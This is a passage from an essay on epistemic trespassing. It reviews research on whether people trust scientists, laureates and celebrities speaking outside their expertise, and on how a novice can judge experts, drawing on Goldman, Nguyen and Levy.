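These findings seem compatible if outsiders do well where someone can test their answers and discard the failures, and worse where people accept their judgment untested. InnoCentive fits the first case. Each problem attracted about ten submissions on average, or roughly 1,600 in all, and 75 of them won. A company that receives one working solution and nine useless ones loses only the time it took to read them. Someone who follows a single outsider's advice on how to treat their cancer has no such protection if that advice is wrong.

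The figures don't show that outsiders were good judges on average. But the low success rate includes entrants working well inside their own fields, and among all entrants, distance from the problem seemed to help slightly, if it had any effect. So testing can't be the whole explanation, and self-selection probably matters just as much. A crystallographer who picks the one problem in fifty that looks like crystallography has a much better chance of being right than one whom a journalist asks about whatever is in the news.

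The pivot penalty is harder to reconcile with the idea that outsiders simply produce more failures and more triumphs than insiders. If they did, their work should appear unusually often among the most cited papers, because scientists also tend to forget failures. It appeared less often. Perhaps scientists are slower to recognise a newcomer's triumph than a firm with a specific problem and a clear test for solving it. Or perhaps researchers who move far from their earlier work are worse at choosing problems, which InnoCentive does for its entrants. Citation counts can't distinguish between these explanations.

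Governments and newspapers often accept political forecasts without question, but Tetlock found that outsiders forecast no worse than specialists. Listening to an outsider reduces accuracy only to the extent that specialists are better, so it makes little difference in political forecasting. The gap between specialists and outsiders is probably much larger in medicine, at least for questions that doctors have tested in good trials.

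Tetlock's design is the best model for a proper test, because he put the same kinds of questions to specialists and outsiders and scored every answer. InnoCentive's records also include bad answers, but show only that they didn't win a prize. A similar experiment in medicine might ask cardiologists, chemists and economists to predict the results of drug trials before publication and say how sure they were. It would show whether the chemists were less accurate than the cardiologists and whether they knew it, which none of the studies of research careers or prize problems can do.

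## Whether people defer to scientists and celebrities outside their specialty

Bad predictions about drug trials by the chemists in such an experiment would do no harm if nobody relied on them. Experiments on trust give some idea of how often people would rely on such predictions.

People may pay attention to a famous physicist's views on diet by reading them or sharing them with friends. They may also believe the views, or go further and change what they eat. People often share claims without believing them, or believe advice but never follow it. Pauling's claims about vitamin C drew all three responses (attention, belief and a change in behavior), but most experiments measure only one.

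A direct test of authority transfer would keep the claim the same and change only the speaker. Some people would read that a drug is recommended by a cardiologist, others by a Nobel-winning physicist, and others by an unknown physicist. If people believed the laureate more than the unknown physicist, success in physics would have increased their trust in the laureate on medicine. Researchers have run many experiments on trust in experts, but few come close to this design.

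### Credentials and agreement

In *Politics matter more than credentials in laypeople's judgments of expertise*, Güngör, Ballantyne and Celniker (2026) first asked 208 American adults what they look for in an expert. Participants rated 18 attributes for topics such as nutrition, stock investments and abortion, and put personal experience, moral character and general intelligence near the top, with relevant degrees and prizes a little lower. The high rating for intelligence suggests one way that trust in an expert could extend to other fields. If people take a physics prize as proof of great intelligence, and think great intelligence is much of what makes someone an expert on nutrition, they have a reason to ask the physicist about nutrition.

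People don't always judge the way they say they do, so in a second study 498 people read short biographies of invented experts and rated how much they trusted each one. The researchers varied seven details independently. Years of research on the topic raised trust by 0.54 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the ratings spread), a relevant degree by 0.53, and recognition from other scientists by 0.41. Weaker evidence of knowledge had much smaller effects, with personal experience of the topic adding 0.16, a degree from a famous university 0.11, and a large public following 0.09.

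These results are fairly reassuring, because people trusted someone with a finance degree more on stocks than someone with a classics degree, although being a self-made multimillionaire made up for having the less relevant degree. But the study didn't compare irrelevant degrees with no degree, so it can't show whether the classics degree increased trust on stocks at all. The biographies also didn't vary whether the person had achieved something great in another field.

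The third study added politics. Its 1,776 participants, some pro-choice and some pro-life, read about the author of a best-selling book on abortion. In one version, the author had a medical degree, a long research career and two earlier books. In the other, the author had a mechanical engineering degree, had worked for ten years at a consulting company, and had taken up the subject only three years before the best-seller. Some participants also learned which side the author was on.

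The author's views affected trust more than twice as much as the author's qualifications did. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants trusted an engineer who agreed with them (5.05) about as much as a doctor whose views they didn't know (4.92). They trusted a doctor who disagreed with them (4.01) about as much as an engineer whose views they didn't know (3.98). The bias was about equally strong on both sides of the debate, and stronger among people who held their views more strongly. Yet few people in the first study said politics mattered much when researchers asked what they look for in an expert.

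This study isn't a clean test of trust in experts outside their field. The engineer had less experience as well as the wrong degree, so the study can't separate the effects of the two. The biography also didn't describe a distinguished engineer, so there was no great reputation to carry over. Güngör and colleagues deliberately chose a stark contrast, and they suggest that people might consider a chemist like Pauling "close enough" to medicine to have a say.

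The participants who trusted the agreeing engineer weren't necessarily deferring to her either. They already held the view she defended, so she hadn't persuaded them of anything. A trespasser gives such people an apparent expert to cite. This could still do harm, because people may hold a belief more stubbornly, or argue for it more successfully, once they can point to a best-selling researcher who shares it. The study didn't measure either effect.

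### The halo effect

Participants who learned that the engineer agreed with them also thought her academic background was more relevant to abortion, though her biography was the same. In UC Irvine's *Why we choose the wrong expert on purpose*, Güngör explains that people do this because they know what a good expert should look like and care enough about credentials to imagine them in someone they already like.

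This resembles the halo effect, in which a good impression of one trait raises judgments of unrelated traits. Edward Thorndike named the effect in 1920, after finding that army officers who thought well of a soldier's physique also tended to think well of his intelligence and character. The officers' ratings matched far too closely to be explained by any real link between physique and leadership.

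In *Epistemic spillovers*, Marks, Copland and colleagues (2019) tested whether people think someone is better at an unrelated task when they share that person's political views. Participants had to work out which coloured shapes were "blaps", not knowing that the researchers had assigned the label at random. Between rounds of this task, they said whether they agreed with political statements, such as the claim that lowering the voting age would interest young people in politics.

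After each answer, the participants saw the answer of one of four computer programs, which were presented to them as other people. Two of the programs agreed with the participant on 80% of the political statements, and the other two on 20%. In each pair, one program classified 80% of the shapes correctly and the other half of them, which is no better than chance. The participants then classified 120 new shapes, choosing each time which of two programs to consult, and they expected a bonus for doing well.

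The 97 people in the first experiment most often consulted the accurate program that shared their politics. They chose it on 33% of occasions, compared with the 25% expected if they had no preference. But they chose the program that shared their politics and answered at random more often (30%) than the accurate program whose politics they disliked (24%), and also rated it the better judge of shapes. When a program disagreed with their own answer, they changed their mind about equally often for these two, 57% of the time for the random program and 58% for the accurate one.

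In a repeat of the experiment with 101 people, the gap between those two programs shrank to 27% against 23%, a difference that could be due to chance. But participants again preferred like-minded programs overall, and again rated the like-minded program that answered at random as better at shapes than the accurate program that disagreed with them politically. It therefore seems safe to say that political agreement makes people look more competent at other things, but it is less certain that it leads others to pass over a better adviser.

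The design probably made the halo effect look stronger than it usually is. The researchers kept only participants who could tell which programs shared their politics, and dropped more than a third of those who started. Each participant also saw each program classify only 20 shapes, so they had to tell a program that got about 16 right from one that got about 10. The halo effect might not have held up if participants had seen a longer record.

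Marks and colleagues directly tested whether a good impression carries over from one field to an unrelated one. But the impression in their study came from political agreement, whereas Pauling had impressed people with his skill. An experiment closer to his case would test whether people who are good at shapes gain influence over others' political opinions. The closest measure in the study was how similar participants thought each program was to them. On average, they didn't rate the programs that were better at shapes as any more similar, but this doesn't show whether they would trust those programs about politics.

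### Experts from another discipline

People are quite good at identifying which kind of expert fits a question when asked. WAMC's *We May Not Need An Electorate Of Scientists* (2016) describes a study in which Rainer Bromme and Eva Thomm gave 98 undergraduates texts adapted from articles in *Science* and *Nature*. The students judged which experts on a list, such as a biologist, an economist and a physicist, might have contributed to each text. For every text, their answers closely matched a benchmark that Bromme and Thomm had built from the research cited in the original article, even though most of the students said they knew very little about the subject.

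The psychologist Tania Lombrozo, who wrote the article, points out that university students probably know more science than most voters, and that people who recognise the right expert when asked may not defer to that expert in everyday life. The list also made the task easier, whereas someone watching television usually sees one scientist and has to notice unprompted that a different one should be answering. The distinctions can also be much finer than the one between a biologist and an economist, as in Gerken's example of the meteorologist.

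Bundi, Hanimann and colleagues (2024), in *The future might be female*, came closer to directly testing what people do without such a list. They showed 1,854 Swiss citizens a quotation in which a professor said that each extra half a degree of warming makes heat waves, heavy rain and droughts more intense and more frequent, and that climate change also aggravates problems such as poverty and terrorism. Some participants read that the speaker was a professor of environmental physics, and others read that it was a professor of sociology. Each professor was speaking partly outside their field, the sociologist about rainfall and the physicist about terrorism.

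The professors' discipline made practically no difference to their credibility. Participants rated both at about 5 out of 7, with a gap of 0.015 points. The researchers had expected the physicist to score higher. Any real difference they missed was probably no more than about an eighth of a point.

The experiment shows that readers didn't mark the professors down for the remark about terrorism. They may have trusted each professor on the whole quotation because half of it was in the right field, but the experiment doesn't establish this. The introduction said that each professor studied the consequences of climate change, so readers could reasonably have taken either for a climate expert. Participants also rated the professor rather than the separate claims, so someone could have found the physicist competent and still ignored the remark about terrorism.

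Other researchers have found that some fields have a much better reputation than others. Lab Manager's *How Much Trust Do People Have in Different Types of Scientists?* reports on a University of Amsterdam study in which trust varied greatly across 45 fields. In an experiment described in *Public perception of scientists*, people choosing between scientists for a local advisory role preferred natural and medical scientists to economists, and the scientist's field mattered more to them than sex or race. *How the public evaluates various sources of scientific information* (2026) found that people rated medical doctors the most credible of six types of source on science and health.

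These studies measure a field's general standing, not whether the field suits the question. That standing could be part of what a trespasser exploits. If people trust doctors as a group and don't think much about which kind of doctor is speaking, an orthopaedic surgeon who testifies about HIV starts with nearly as much trust as an infectious diseases physician would. The physicist and the sociologist may have done equally well because many readers saw both simply as professors.

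### Scientists, gurus and nonsense

*The Einstein effect provides global evidence for scientific source credibility effects* (Hoogeveen, Haaf and colleagues, 2022) opens with a remark by the neuroradiologist Scott Atlas in a debate about Covid-19: "You're supposed to believe the science, and I'm telling you the science". To test how much authority people give scientists just for being scientists, the researchers used meaningless statements, which no one could judge on their content.

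In 24 countries, 10,195 people read one passage of impressive-sounding nonsense from a scientist and another from a spiritual guru. They rated the scientist's passage 0.70 points more credible on average, on a scale from 1 to 7. People rated the scientist higher in every country, but the gap was smaller among religious people. The researchers had expected no overall difference because they thought religious people would find the guru more credible. They also examined a survey of 117,191 people in 143 countries and found that people trusted scientists more than traditional healers in all but three countries.

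Seventy-six percent of participants rated the scientist's nonsense at or above the middle of the credibility scale, compared with 55% for the guru's. These figures may make people look more gullible than they are. The middle was the most typical answer, and Hoogeveen and colleagues think many people chose it because they couldn't tell whether the passage was credible, which is a sensible response to a statement nobody could understand. Participants also had nothing to gain by thinking harder.

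The study had no version without a named speaker, so the gap of 0.70 could mean that the scientist raised the passage's credibility, that the guru lowered it, or both. Ratings of the guru varied more with participants' religion, which suggests that at least some of the effect came from distrust of gurus. The scientist also appeared in front of a chalkboard and the guru in front of stars, so participants may have been reacting partly to how the two men looked. A separate study that the researchers cite did include a version with no speaker. It found that nonsense seemed more profound when people thought it came from Aristotle or the Dalai Lama than when no speaker was named.

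This experiment measures how much benefit of the doubt people give a scientist when they can't judge the content. It doesn't test trespassing, because the scientist's statements were nonsense and so belonged to no field. A trespasser would benefit in the same way only if the audience thought of them mainly as a scientist and less as a physicist or a radiologist. In his remark, Atlas seems to encourage this by speaking for "the science" as if it were a single field.

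Technical detail that adds nothing to a claim may have a similar effect. Hoogeveen and colleagues cite experiments in which irrelevant neuroscience, or an equation that made no sense, improved people's opinion of a claim, but only if they had little training in neuroscience or mathematics. Later attempts to repeat some of this work suggest that a picture of a brain doesn't have this effect on its own. Naming an expert also had a modest effect in an American study described by Dolan (2025) in *Liberals trust experts more than conservatives, but expert labels still matter*. People found scientific claims more accurate when the researchers attributed them to specific experts.

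### Celebrities and public health

Singers and actors are an extreme case, because hardly anyone thinks their work qualifies them to give medical advice. Any extra trust people place in their medical advice has to come from their fame or from affection for them.

*Do Celebrity Endorsements Matter?* (Alatas, Chandrasekhar and colleagues, 2024) measured how much attention celebrities can attract. In Indonesia, 46 celebrities and organisations with a combined 7.8 million followers let the researchers send messages promoting vaccination from their Twitter accounts. The difficulty was separating the effect of a celebrity's name from the effect of reaching so many people.

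To measure the effect of a celebrity's name, the researchers used a feature of how Twitter displayed messages. If a celebrity wrote a message and a fan passed it on, the fan's own followers saw the celebrity's name. If the celebrity had only passed on an ordinary person's message, and the fan then passed it on again, the fan's followers saw the ordinary person's name and didn't know a celebrity was involved. People were 72% more likely to like or pass on a message when they could see that it came from a celebrity.

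About two thirds of the celebrities' effect came from writing the message themselves rather than passing on someone else's. Citing a medical source seems to have made their vaccine messages spread less, since messages that did so got 27% fewer retweets. A citation may simply make a message feel less personal, or more like an advertisement from the health ministry, so this doesn't show that Indonesians distrust doctors.

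These results concern attention, but the researchers also used telephone surveys to look for changes in belief. The surveys reached 2,441 people, according to J-PAL's *Celebrity Twitter endorsement for an immunization public health campaign in Indonesia*. People who happened to see more of the campaign held fewer incorrect beliefs about vaccination and reported more vaccination among their friends and neighbours. In an earlier version of the paper, *When Celebrities Speak* (2019), the researchers called this part of the evidence "suggestive".

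The surveys compared people who saw more of the campaign with people who saw less, so they can't show that people believed the messages because celebrities had sent them. Someone might have learned just as much from a poster at a clinic. The evidence on behaviour is even less direct, because people who hear a lot about vaccination may talk about it more and so find out about vaccinations that their neighbours would have had anyway.

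Celebrities did much worse in *The effect of spokesperson attribution on public health message sharing* (2021), a study from the first weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic. Abu-Akel, Spitz and West showed 12,194 people in six countries a message recommending social distancing and asked how likely they were to share it, on a scale from 1 to 7. Some people saw only the message. Others also read that it was supported by the immunologist Anthony Fauci, a senior politician from their own country, the actor Tom Hanks or the media personality Kim Kardashian.

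Only Fauci made people more willing to share the message than they were with no name attached, and the increase was just 0.28 points. The politician reduced their willingness by 0.23 points, Hanks by 0.39 and Kardashian by 1.57. In *Who Is Listening?* (2021), a survey of 705 Swiss adults, the same three researchers found that a government official won more support for social distancing than a celebrity did.

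Differences between the audiences may explain why the results from Indonesia and the pandemic seem to conflict. Many of the Indonesians had chosen to follow the celebrity, or at least followed someone who had. Abu-Akel and colleagues recruited most of their participants through Facebook advertisements, and many of those people presumably had no interest in Kardashian. Participants who said they liked her were more willing to share the message than people who saw it without a name. This fits the explanation, but the researchers asked whether people liked her after showing them the message, which may have affected the answers.

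Participants also reported only what they would share, so the study gives little evidence about whether anyone believed Kim Kardashian less. Someone might agree with a message about social distancing and still not want friends to see them quoting her. The study doesn't test trust in scientists outside their field either, because Fauci was speaking about his own subject. Adding a famous astrophysicist and comparing his results with Fauci's and Hanks's would have helped show whether people were responding to scientific fame or to expertise in immunology.

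*Social Media for Public Health* cites an experiment that did measure belief. Researchers showed 1,489 adults a Facebook post with an article about diabetes. When a public figure they trusted had shared it, 51% considered the article well reported and trustworthy, but only 34% did when someone they distrusted had shared it. Because the article was the same, trust in the person sharing it affected what people thought of the facts. As with the guru, though, the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap came from trust and how much from distrust.

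Evidence that celebrities change behaviour is harder to find. According to the same paper, condom use rose among Black and Hispanic Americans around the time the basketball player Magic Johnson announced in 1991 that he had HIV. Many other things could have contributed, including the news coverage that followed. Johnson was also reporting his own diagnosis, which he knew first-hand, rather than asking people to accept his judgment on a medical question.

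### What political statements cost scientists

Experts who speak outside their field can also lose some of the trust they have within it. In 2020 the journal *Nature* went outside its scientific expertise to endorse Joe Biden for president. *Politicized Scientists* (Alabrese, Capozza and Garg, 2024) cites a 2023 study by Zhang as evidence that scientific endorsements can polarise people's views of the publisher and of science as a whole. A reader who distrusts *Nature* because of its politics might also discount what it publishes about vaccines.

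Alabrese and colleagues studied the same problem for individual scientists, first examining the Twitter posts of about 98,000 American academics from 2016 to 2022. They found that 44% of the academics had taken a side at least once on abortion, climate action, immigration, income redistribution or racial equality, compared with 7% of other American users. Fewer than a third of the academics' posts on these subjects related to research.

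The researchers then showed 1,700 Americans profiles of invented scientists, with political posts modelled on real ones. Participants found politically neutral scientists the most credible. They rated strongly Republican scientists 39% less credible than neutral ones, strongly Democratic scientists 11% less credible, and moderates on either side 7% to 9% less credible. They were also less willing to read an opinion piece by a partisan scientist, and the largest drop was 42%, for strong Republicans. A second sample of 2,000 people gave similar results.

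The 135 journalists who took part reacted even more unevenly. They rated Republican scientists 33% less credible than neutral ones and were 40% less likely to include them in a newsletter. For Democratic scientists, the differences were 5% and 2%, small enough to be due to chance. Most of the journalists were liberal, and the conservatives among them were about as biased in the other direction. These biases can affect which experts the public hears from, since journalists decide whom to quote.

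These results fit partisanship better than a penalty for trespassing. Democrats rated Democratic scientists about as highly as neutral ones, and Republicans generally preferred moderately Republican scientists. The scientist's field made no significant difference to credibility. In a further experiment, all the invented scientists were economists, and some only shared research on a politically charged topic. Democrats found these economists more credible when the research suited Democratic views, and Republicans found them less credible when it didn't suit Republican views, even though the economists had stayed within their field. Participants were also more likely to sign up for a newsletter from scientists who shared their politics, so the bias affected their behavior as well as their ratings.

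Some political statements do little harm to a scientist's credibility. Alabrese and colleagues mention an earlier experiment by Kotcher and others, who found that climate scientists lost very little credibility by advocating a policy, except when they supported nuclear power. Audiences may expect climate scientists to have views on climate policy, and so learn little about their politics from hearing those views.

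In a survey of 128 scientists, most thought it more acceptable to express opinions within their expertise than on unrelated topics. They expected the former to improve their reputation slightly and the latter to harm it slightly. They also overestimated the penalty for political posts, and many said they hesitated to share their views at all. A later version of the paper, *Politicized scientists* (2025), reports a consensus among scientists for limiting political expression outside their expertise.

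Hyde (2026), in *Science Shouldn't Be Political*, goes further and argues that scientists should generally stay out of politics. He allows exceptions only where science gains more from their involvement than it loses in public trust. That is a reasonable rule for a journal deciding whether to endorse a candidate, because others can do that just as well. It is harder to defend for a scientist whose own research bears on a law, since her silence could keep the public from learning something that only she and a few colleagues know.

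The penalty is also a poor deterrent to trespassing because it depends heavily on the audience. A chemist may lose no credibility by telling sympathetic followers what to think about immigration, while an economist who has studied immigration for twenty years can lose credibility with some of her readers just by reporting her findings.

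## What success in one field tells a listener about another

Discounting an economist's findings because of her politics is probably a mistake, but taking a chemist's advice on diet more seriously because he has a Nobel Prize may not be, since the prize could be some evidence that he is right. The strength of that evidence depends on what a listener can find out about a speaker without knowing the subject, and on how closely ability in one field correlates with ability in another.

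### What a novice can go on

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagines a novice who must choose between two apparent experts who disagree. He lists five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people who assess experts (including degrees and licences), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

When two experts disagree, novices usually can't judge the arguments directly, because these rely on technical claims. But they may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman treats this as a sign of greater expertise, though not a conclusive one. He is warier of quick, smooth answers, since a well-coached witness can give those without knowing much. The same warning applies to distinguished trespassers, who may have spent decades answering hostile questions about their work and can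 sound fluent outside their field too.

An expert's interests are easier to find out about. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A novice who knows only that a drug company sponsored a study therefore has a reason to treat a favourable conclusion with caution.

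Agreement among experts is good evidence only if they are at least partly independent of one another. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and a doctor is four times as likely to endorse it if it is true than if it is false. Her endorsement raises its probability to 80%. If a second, equally reliable doctor reaches the same view from separate evidence, the odds rise to 16 to 1, or about 94%. But if the second doctor was just as likely to follow the first when the claim was false as when it was true, her agreement leaves the probability at 80%. Goldman shows that this holds even if she follows the first doctor only 40% of the time. By the same reasoning, a hundred newspapers that repeat a laureate's opinion on diet add no evidence for it unless some of them checked it.

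Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be a novice's best evidence, although it isn't obvious how a novice could tell whether the expert's answers were right. His solution is that novices can sometimes check a statement later, even if they couldn't assess it when it was made. His example is a prediction of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Hardly anyone alive in 2000 could work out whether it was true, but anyone in Santa Fe on that day will be able to see. If the same person keeps getting such predictions right, novices can infer that she has special knowledge, even if they never learn how she does it.

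Repairs can be checked in a similar way, since a car owner who couldn't have diagnosed the fault can tell that the engine now starts. Luck is an unlikely explanation for success when there are many possible answers, as when a doctor picks a drug that works from among tens of thousands, or engineers find a series of steps that lands a spacecraft on the moon. Novices can also extend their trust from experts they have checked to people those experts train or recommend. Goldman admits that novices only occasionally know the records of the experts in front of them, and that a juror can't leave the courtroom to look up those records.

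Goldman uses "track record" to mean success on earlier questions in the field at issue. Pauling's record in chemistry would not count as a track record on colds. A listener who relies on it anyway is assuming that people who are very good at chemistry also tend to be good at medicine.

### Cognitive islands

Some fields have no track record that novices can check. In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, Nguyen calls checkable fields "obvious" and all others "subtle". Axe-throwing is obvious, and so is aeronautical engineering, since planes rarely crash. Particle physics is subtle, but working reactors let outsiders check it indirectly. A subtle field with no such link to an obvious one is a cognitive island, where only experts can recognise other experts.

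Nguyen considers ethics, along with aesthetics, one of the likeliest examples of an island. Someone with poor moral judgment won't recognise good moral advice, and no other field seems to depend on getting ethics right the way bridge-building depends on mechanics. The philosopher Sarah McGrath has made the related point that there is no moral equivalent of an eye test. Nguyen is mainly interested in what follows if ethics is an island, and doesn't try to prove that it is.

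The claim is plausible for purely moral questions, but practical ones usually have a factual part that outsiders can check. For example, whether longer prison sentences deter burglars is a question for statisticians, but whether it is fair to punish one burglar more harshly to deter others is a moral question. A criminologist could have an excellent record on the first and no special competence on the second. A listener who asks her whether sentences should be longer may not notice when her answer moves from the factual question to the moral one.

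Another philosopher, Michael Cholbi, concluded that moral experts are useless as advisers because only people who don't need their advice can identify them. Nguyen replies that hardly anyone is a complete moral novice. He imagines someone whose moral judgment is generally sound but who often fails to see when a joke is racially insensitive. This person has found his friend Jed's judgment reliable on other moral matters, so when Jed tells him that his Halloween costume is offensive, he believes him.

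Trusting Jed on further moral questions is a small and reasonable transfer of authority, because his friend can assess him on some moral questions and has grounds to think that the skill extends to others. A physicist's success in physics gives the friend no such grounds, unless he has reason to think that people who are good at physics also tend to have good moral judgment.

Islands are most dangerous for people with bad judgment, because they use that judgment to choose their advisers. Nguyen's example is an enraged racist who picks even more fanatical racists as advisers and grows more confident when they agree with him. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber and points out that it doesn't require laziness or bad faith. Someone worried about this might ignore his own moral views and choose an adviser by something he could check, such as brilliance in mathematics. He would then escape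 the echo chamber, but he would have no reason to expect better advice unless people who are brilliant at mathematics also tend to have better moral judgment.

### The inference in numbers

In a simple statistical model, ability in fields A and B is jointly normal, which means roughly that each follows a bell curve and that the relationship between them is a straight line. How well ability in A predicts ability in B depends on their correlation r, which ranges from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they match perfectly. If someone is z standard deviations above average in A, their expected ability in B is rz standard deviations above average. Their actual ability in B will vary around that figure with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²).

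Suppose, using invented figures, that a laureate is 4 standard deviations above average in chemistry, a level about one person in 30,000 reaches. A competent nutrition specialist is 2.5 above average in nutrition, a level about one in 160 reaches. If the correlation r between ability in the two fields is 0.3, the laureate's expected ability in nutrition is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.09), or about 0.95. The laureate then has about a 9% chance of reaching the specialist's level. If r is 0.8, the expected ability is 3.2, the standard deviation is 0.6, and the chance is about 88%.

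| Correlation (r) | Laureate's expected ability in nutrition | Spread | Chance of being above average | Chance of matching the specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 50% | 0.6% |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.95 | 90% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.87 | 99% | 28% |
| 0.8 | 3.2 | 0.60 | over 99.9% | 88% |

With a correlation of 0.3, the prize is fairly strong evidence. The laureate is about fourteen times as likely as a random person to match the specialist, and has a 90% chance of being above average. A listener should therefore choose the laureate over a stranger, but should prefer the specialist if one is available, because there is still a 91% chance that the laureate falls short of the specialist. People may well be right that a Nobel laureate knows more about nutrition than they do, but that doesn't show that he knows more than a dietitian. For the laureate to have an even chance of matching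 the specialist, the correlation would have to be 0.625.

The model probably overestimates the laureate's ability in other fields. It assumes that the relationship between ability in one field and ability in another stays linear at the highest levels, but someone who reaches the top in chemistry has usually spent decades on it that they could have spent on something else. Prizes also depend partly on luck, so a winner may be less exceptional at chemistry than the prize suggests.

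The model does not, however, account for how the speaker came to comment on the topic. A laureate deserves more trust than the formula implies if she turns down most questions and answers only those she has studied, but not if a television producer invited her for her fame.

The model also compares people's general ability, while listeners usually want to know whether one particular answer is right. According to *Expert authority and its assessment* (2025), expertise and authority can differ, because a person's authority on a question depends on how well founded her belief about it is. A good nutritionist may have a poorly founded opinion about one vitamin, and a chemist who has spent a year studying that vitamin may have a better one.

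### When nobody can estimate the correlation

To estimate r, the correlation between success in two fields, someone has to score many people in both. This is feasible for chemistry and short-range forecasting, because forecasts can be checked against what happens. But nobody can calculate the correlation between chemistry and moral judgment without a way to score moral judgment. That correlation might be high or low, and a listener can't tell which from a laureate's success in chemistry.

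This uncertainty matters a great deal because the laureate's chance of matching the specialist is 9% if r is 0.3 and 88% if r is 0.8. A listener who considered those two values equally likely would put the chance at about 48%. That figure mostly reflects the listener's ignorance of r, though it may look like a balanced assessment of the laureate.

Success in fields where people can check the answers may be a poor guide to success in fields where they can't, because checking lets people learn from their mistakes. If success in physics went with success in ten checkable fields, it might also go with success in an eleventh that nobody can check. But those who succeeded may just be quick learners, who may do no better than anyone else when they can't find out that they were wrong.

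If experts in field B did the scoring instead, the result would be a correlation between success in A and reputation among B's experts, which is useful only if those experts are good judges. On a cognitive island, an outsider can't tell whether they are. Nguyen's links between fields don't solve this either. Working reactors are a reason to trust physicists about particles but not about just wars, because whether a reactor works doesn't depend on physicists' views about war.

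If nobody can score performance in a field, the specialist's 2.5 is also a guess. Tetlock's political specialists were no more accurate than experts forecasting outside their specialty, and nobody could have known that before he scored them. So an unknown correlation should make a listener less sure about the laureate, but it doesn't automatically justify deferring to whoever has the relevant job title. A specialist in ethics has at least read the main arguments and heard the objections to them, which is a modest reason to start with her.

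### Intelligence, honesty and care

When r is above zero, the two fields must have something in common. It may be a specific method, such as the statistics used in both crop trials and drug trials. Listeners more often seem to have a general trait in mind, such as intelligence. The Americans whom Güngör and colleagues surveyed put intelligence near the top of what they look for in an expert.

Intelligence probably makes people better at most intellectual work, but mainly by helping them learn. A brilliant chemist who has never read a trial of vitamin C doesn't know what the trials found. Nguyen also cites the philosopher Julia Driver's observation that an "aura of intelligence" is a poor guide to moral expertise. This seems right, since clever people have defended terrible causes. But if ethics really is an island, nobody can measure the correlation between intelligence and moral expertise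 well enough to convince someone who disagrees about which causes were terrible.

Honesty may carry over from one field to another better than knowledge does. A scientist who publishes results that embarrass her own theory has shown some willingness to tell unwelcome truths, and she may well do the same when she talks about vaccines. De Cruz (2020), in *Believing to belong*, reports that people judge speakers both by their competence and by whether they wish their listeners well. Even toddlers prefer to learn from people who have been accurate before and from people they know.

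Honesty can't make up for missing competence, because it guarantees only that speakers say what they believe. If a speaker's beliefs about a subject are right 55% of the time, her honest statements about it will also be right 55% of the time. De Cruz notes that most creationists with doctorates earned them in fields unrelated to evolutionary biology. Many of them are presumably sincere, but that isn't evidence that they are right about, for example, the age of a fossil.

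An honest expert is more useful if she knows the limits of her knowledge, because she will admit when she has reached them. A careful expert is more likely to know those limits, because she looks for evidence against her view before she announces it. The historians Wineburg studied seem to have kept this habit when working on periods they didn't specialize in. Even so, a careful outsider may not know which studies the specialists have stopped trusting. A listener with a question about nutrition may therefore do best to ask an honest and careful physicist which nutritionist to consult.

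### Levy's objection

All this advice works only if novices can use such evidence to choose experts better. In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, Levy denies that they can, at least in the persistent disputes where people most need help. He accepts that Goldman's criteria are real signs of reliability, but argues that applying them well takes expertise.

Goldman's novice has to know whether experts who agree are merely following one another, but scientists can't work without relying on one another. A biologist accepts much of evolutionary theory on trust, and some papers have thousands of authors, none of whom could repeat everyone else's work. A novice would have to know how much reliance is normal in a field to judge whether a consensus there is suspicious.

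Track records are also harder to interpret than Goldman suggests. If a mechanic replaces the brake pads and the car stops properly, the owner has evidence that he can fit brake pads, but not that the old ones needed replacing. Levy says the owner would need something like an experiment that randomly assigned many drivers to mechanics to find that out.

In public disputes, experts disagree about the record itself. Levy compares the estimate of extra cancer deaths after the 2008 recession with evidence that overall death rates tend to fall in recessions. Experts still haven't reconciled these findings, even though deaths are among the easiest outcomes to count. Levy accepts that some records are easy for anyone to read, but says disputes about them tend not to last: "were the criterion useful, we'd already have used it by now".

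Levy then applies the argument against trespassing to the listener. If a distinguished scientist is unreliable when she settles a question in someone else's field, a novice who settles a dispute between that field's experts should be even less reliable. The novice isn't strictly a trespasser, but the judgment has the same defect. Levy grants that it does less harm to other people, since a novice has no prestige that could mislead them.

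To decide whether a speaker is trespassing, a listener has to judge where fields end and how well skills carry between them. Levy discusses William Happer, a physicist who denies that humans are causing climate change. Climate science employs many physicists, so Happer's discipline doesn't settle whether he is trespassing.

Levy thinks people already use Goldman's criteria, but only to extend their existing trust. Someone who trusts the major universities trusts the professors they appoint, and a climate sceptic trusts the experts recommended by the different institutions he trusts. Both may check credentials carefully, and the sceptic's mistake is that he trusted the wrong institutions to begin with. Levy's critics Duc, Hiernaux and Sartenaer took this to mean that novices can't gain knowledge from experts. In his reply, *Knowledge about skepticism* (2026), Levy says they can, but that the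 criteria don't provide the independent basis for trust that Goldman wanted.

### Building institutions that deserve trust

Levy would rather improve the signals that novices receive than teach them to judge experts. He compares the problem to trade. As societies grew and people began to buy from strangers, they could no longer judge goods and borrowers by personal reputation, so governments made rules, and merchants formed trade associations and stock exchanges. Levy wants something similar for knowledge, so that reliable news sources reach more people, real experts are more visible than charlatans, and institutions that the public trusts endorse well-tested claims. He admits that this could give dangerous power to whoever runs the system.

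Broadcasters could deal with trespassers by always matching their guests to their questions, which seems a good approach. Millions of viewers would no longer have to work out how much an atmospheric chemist, for example, knows about fish. It would also help people who never think to ask whether a guest is an expert on the subject.

The best reply to Levy is Satta's point about jurors, that spotting a trespasser is often much easier than settling a dispute between specialists. The jurors in the Weeks trial didn't need to know how well orthopaedic surgery prepares someone to study HIV, because they could see that another witness ran an HIV research programme. Happer's case shows that people can't always recognise a trespasser, but many cases are more like the surgeon's.

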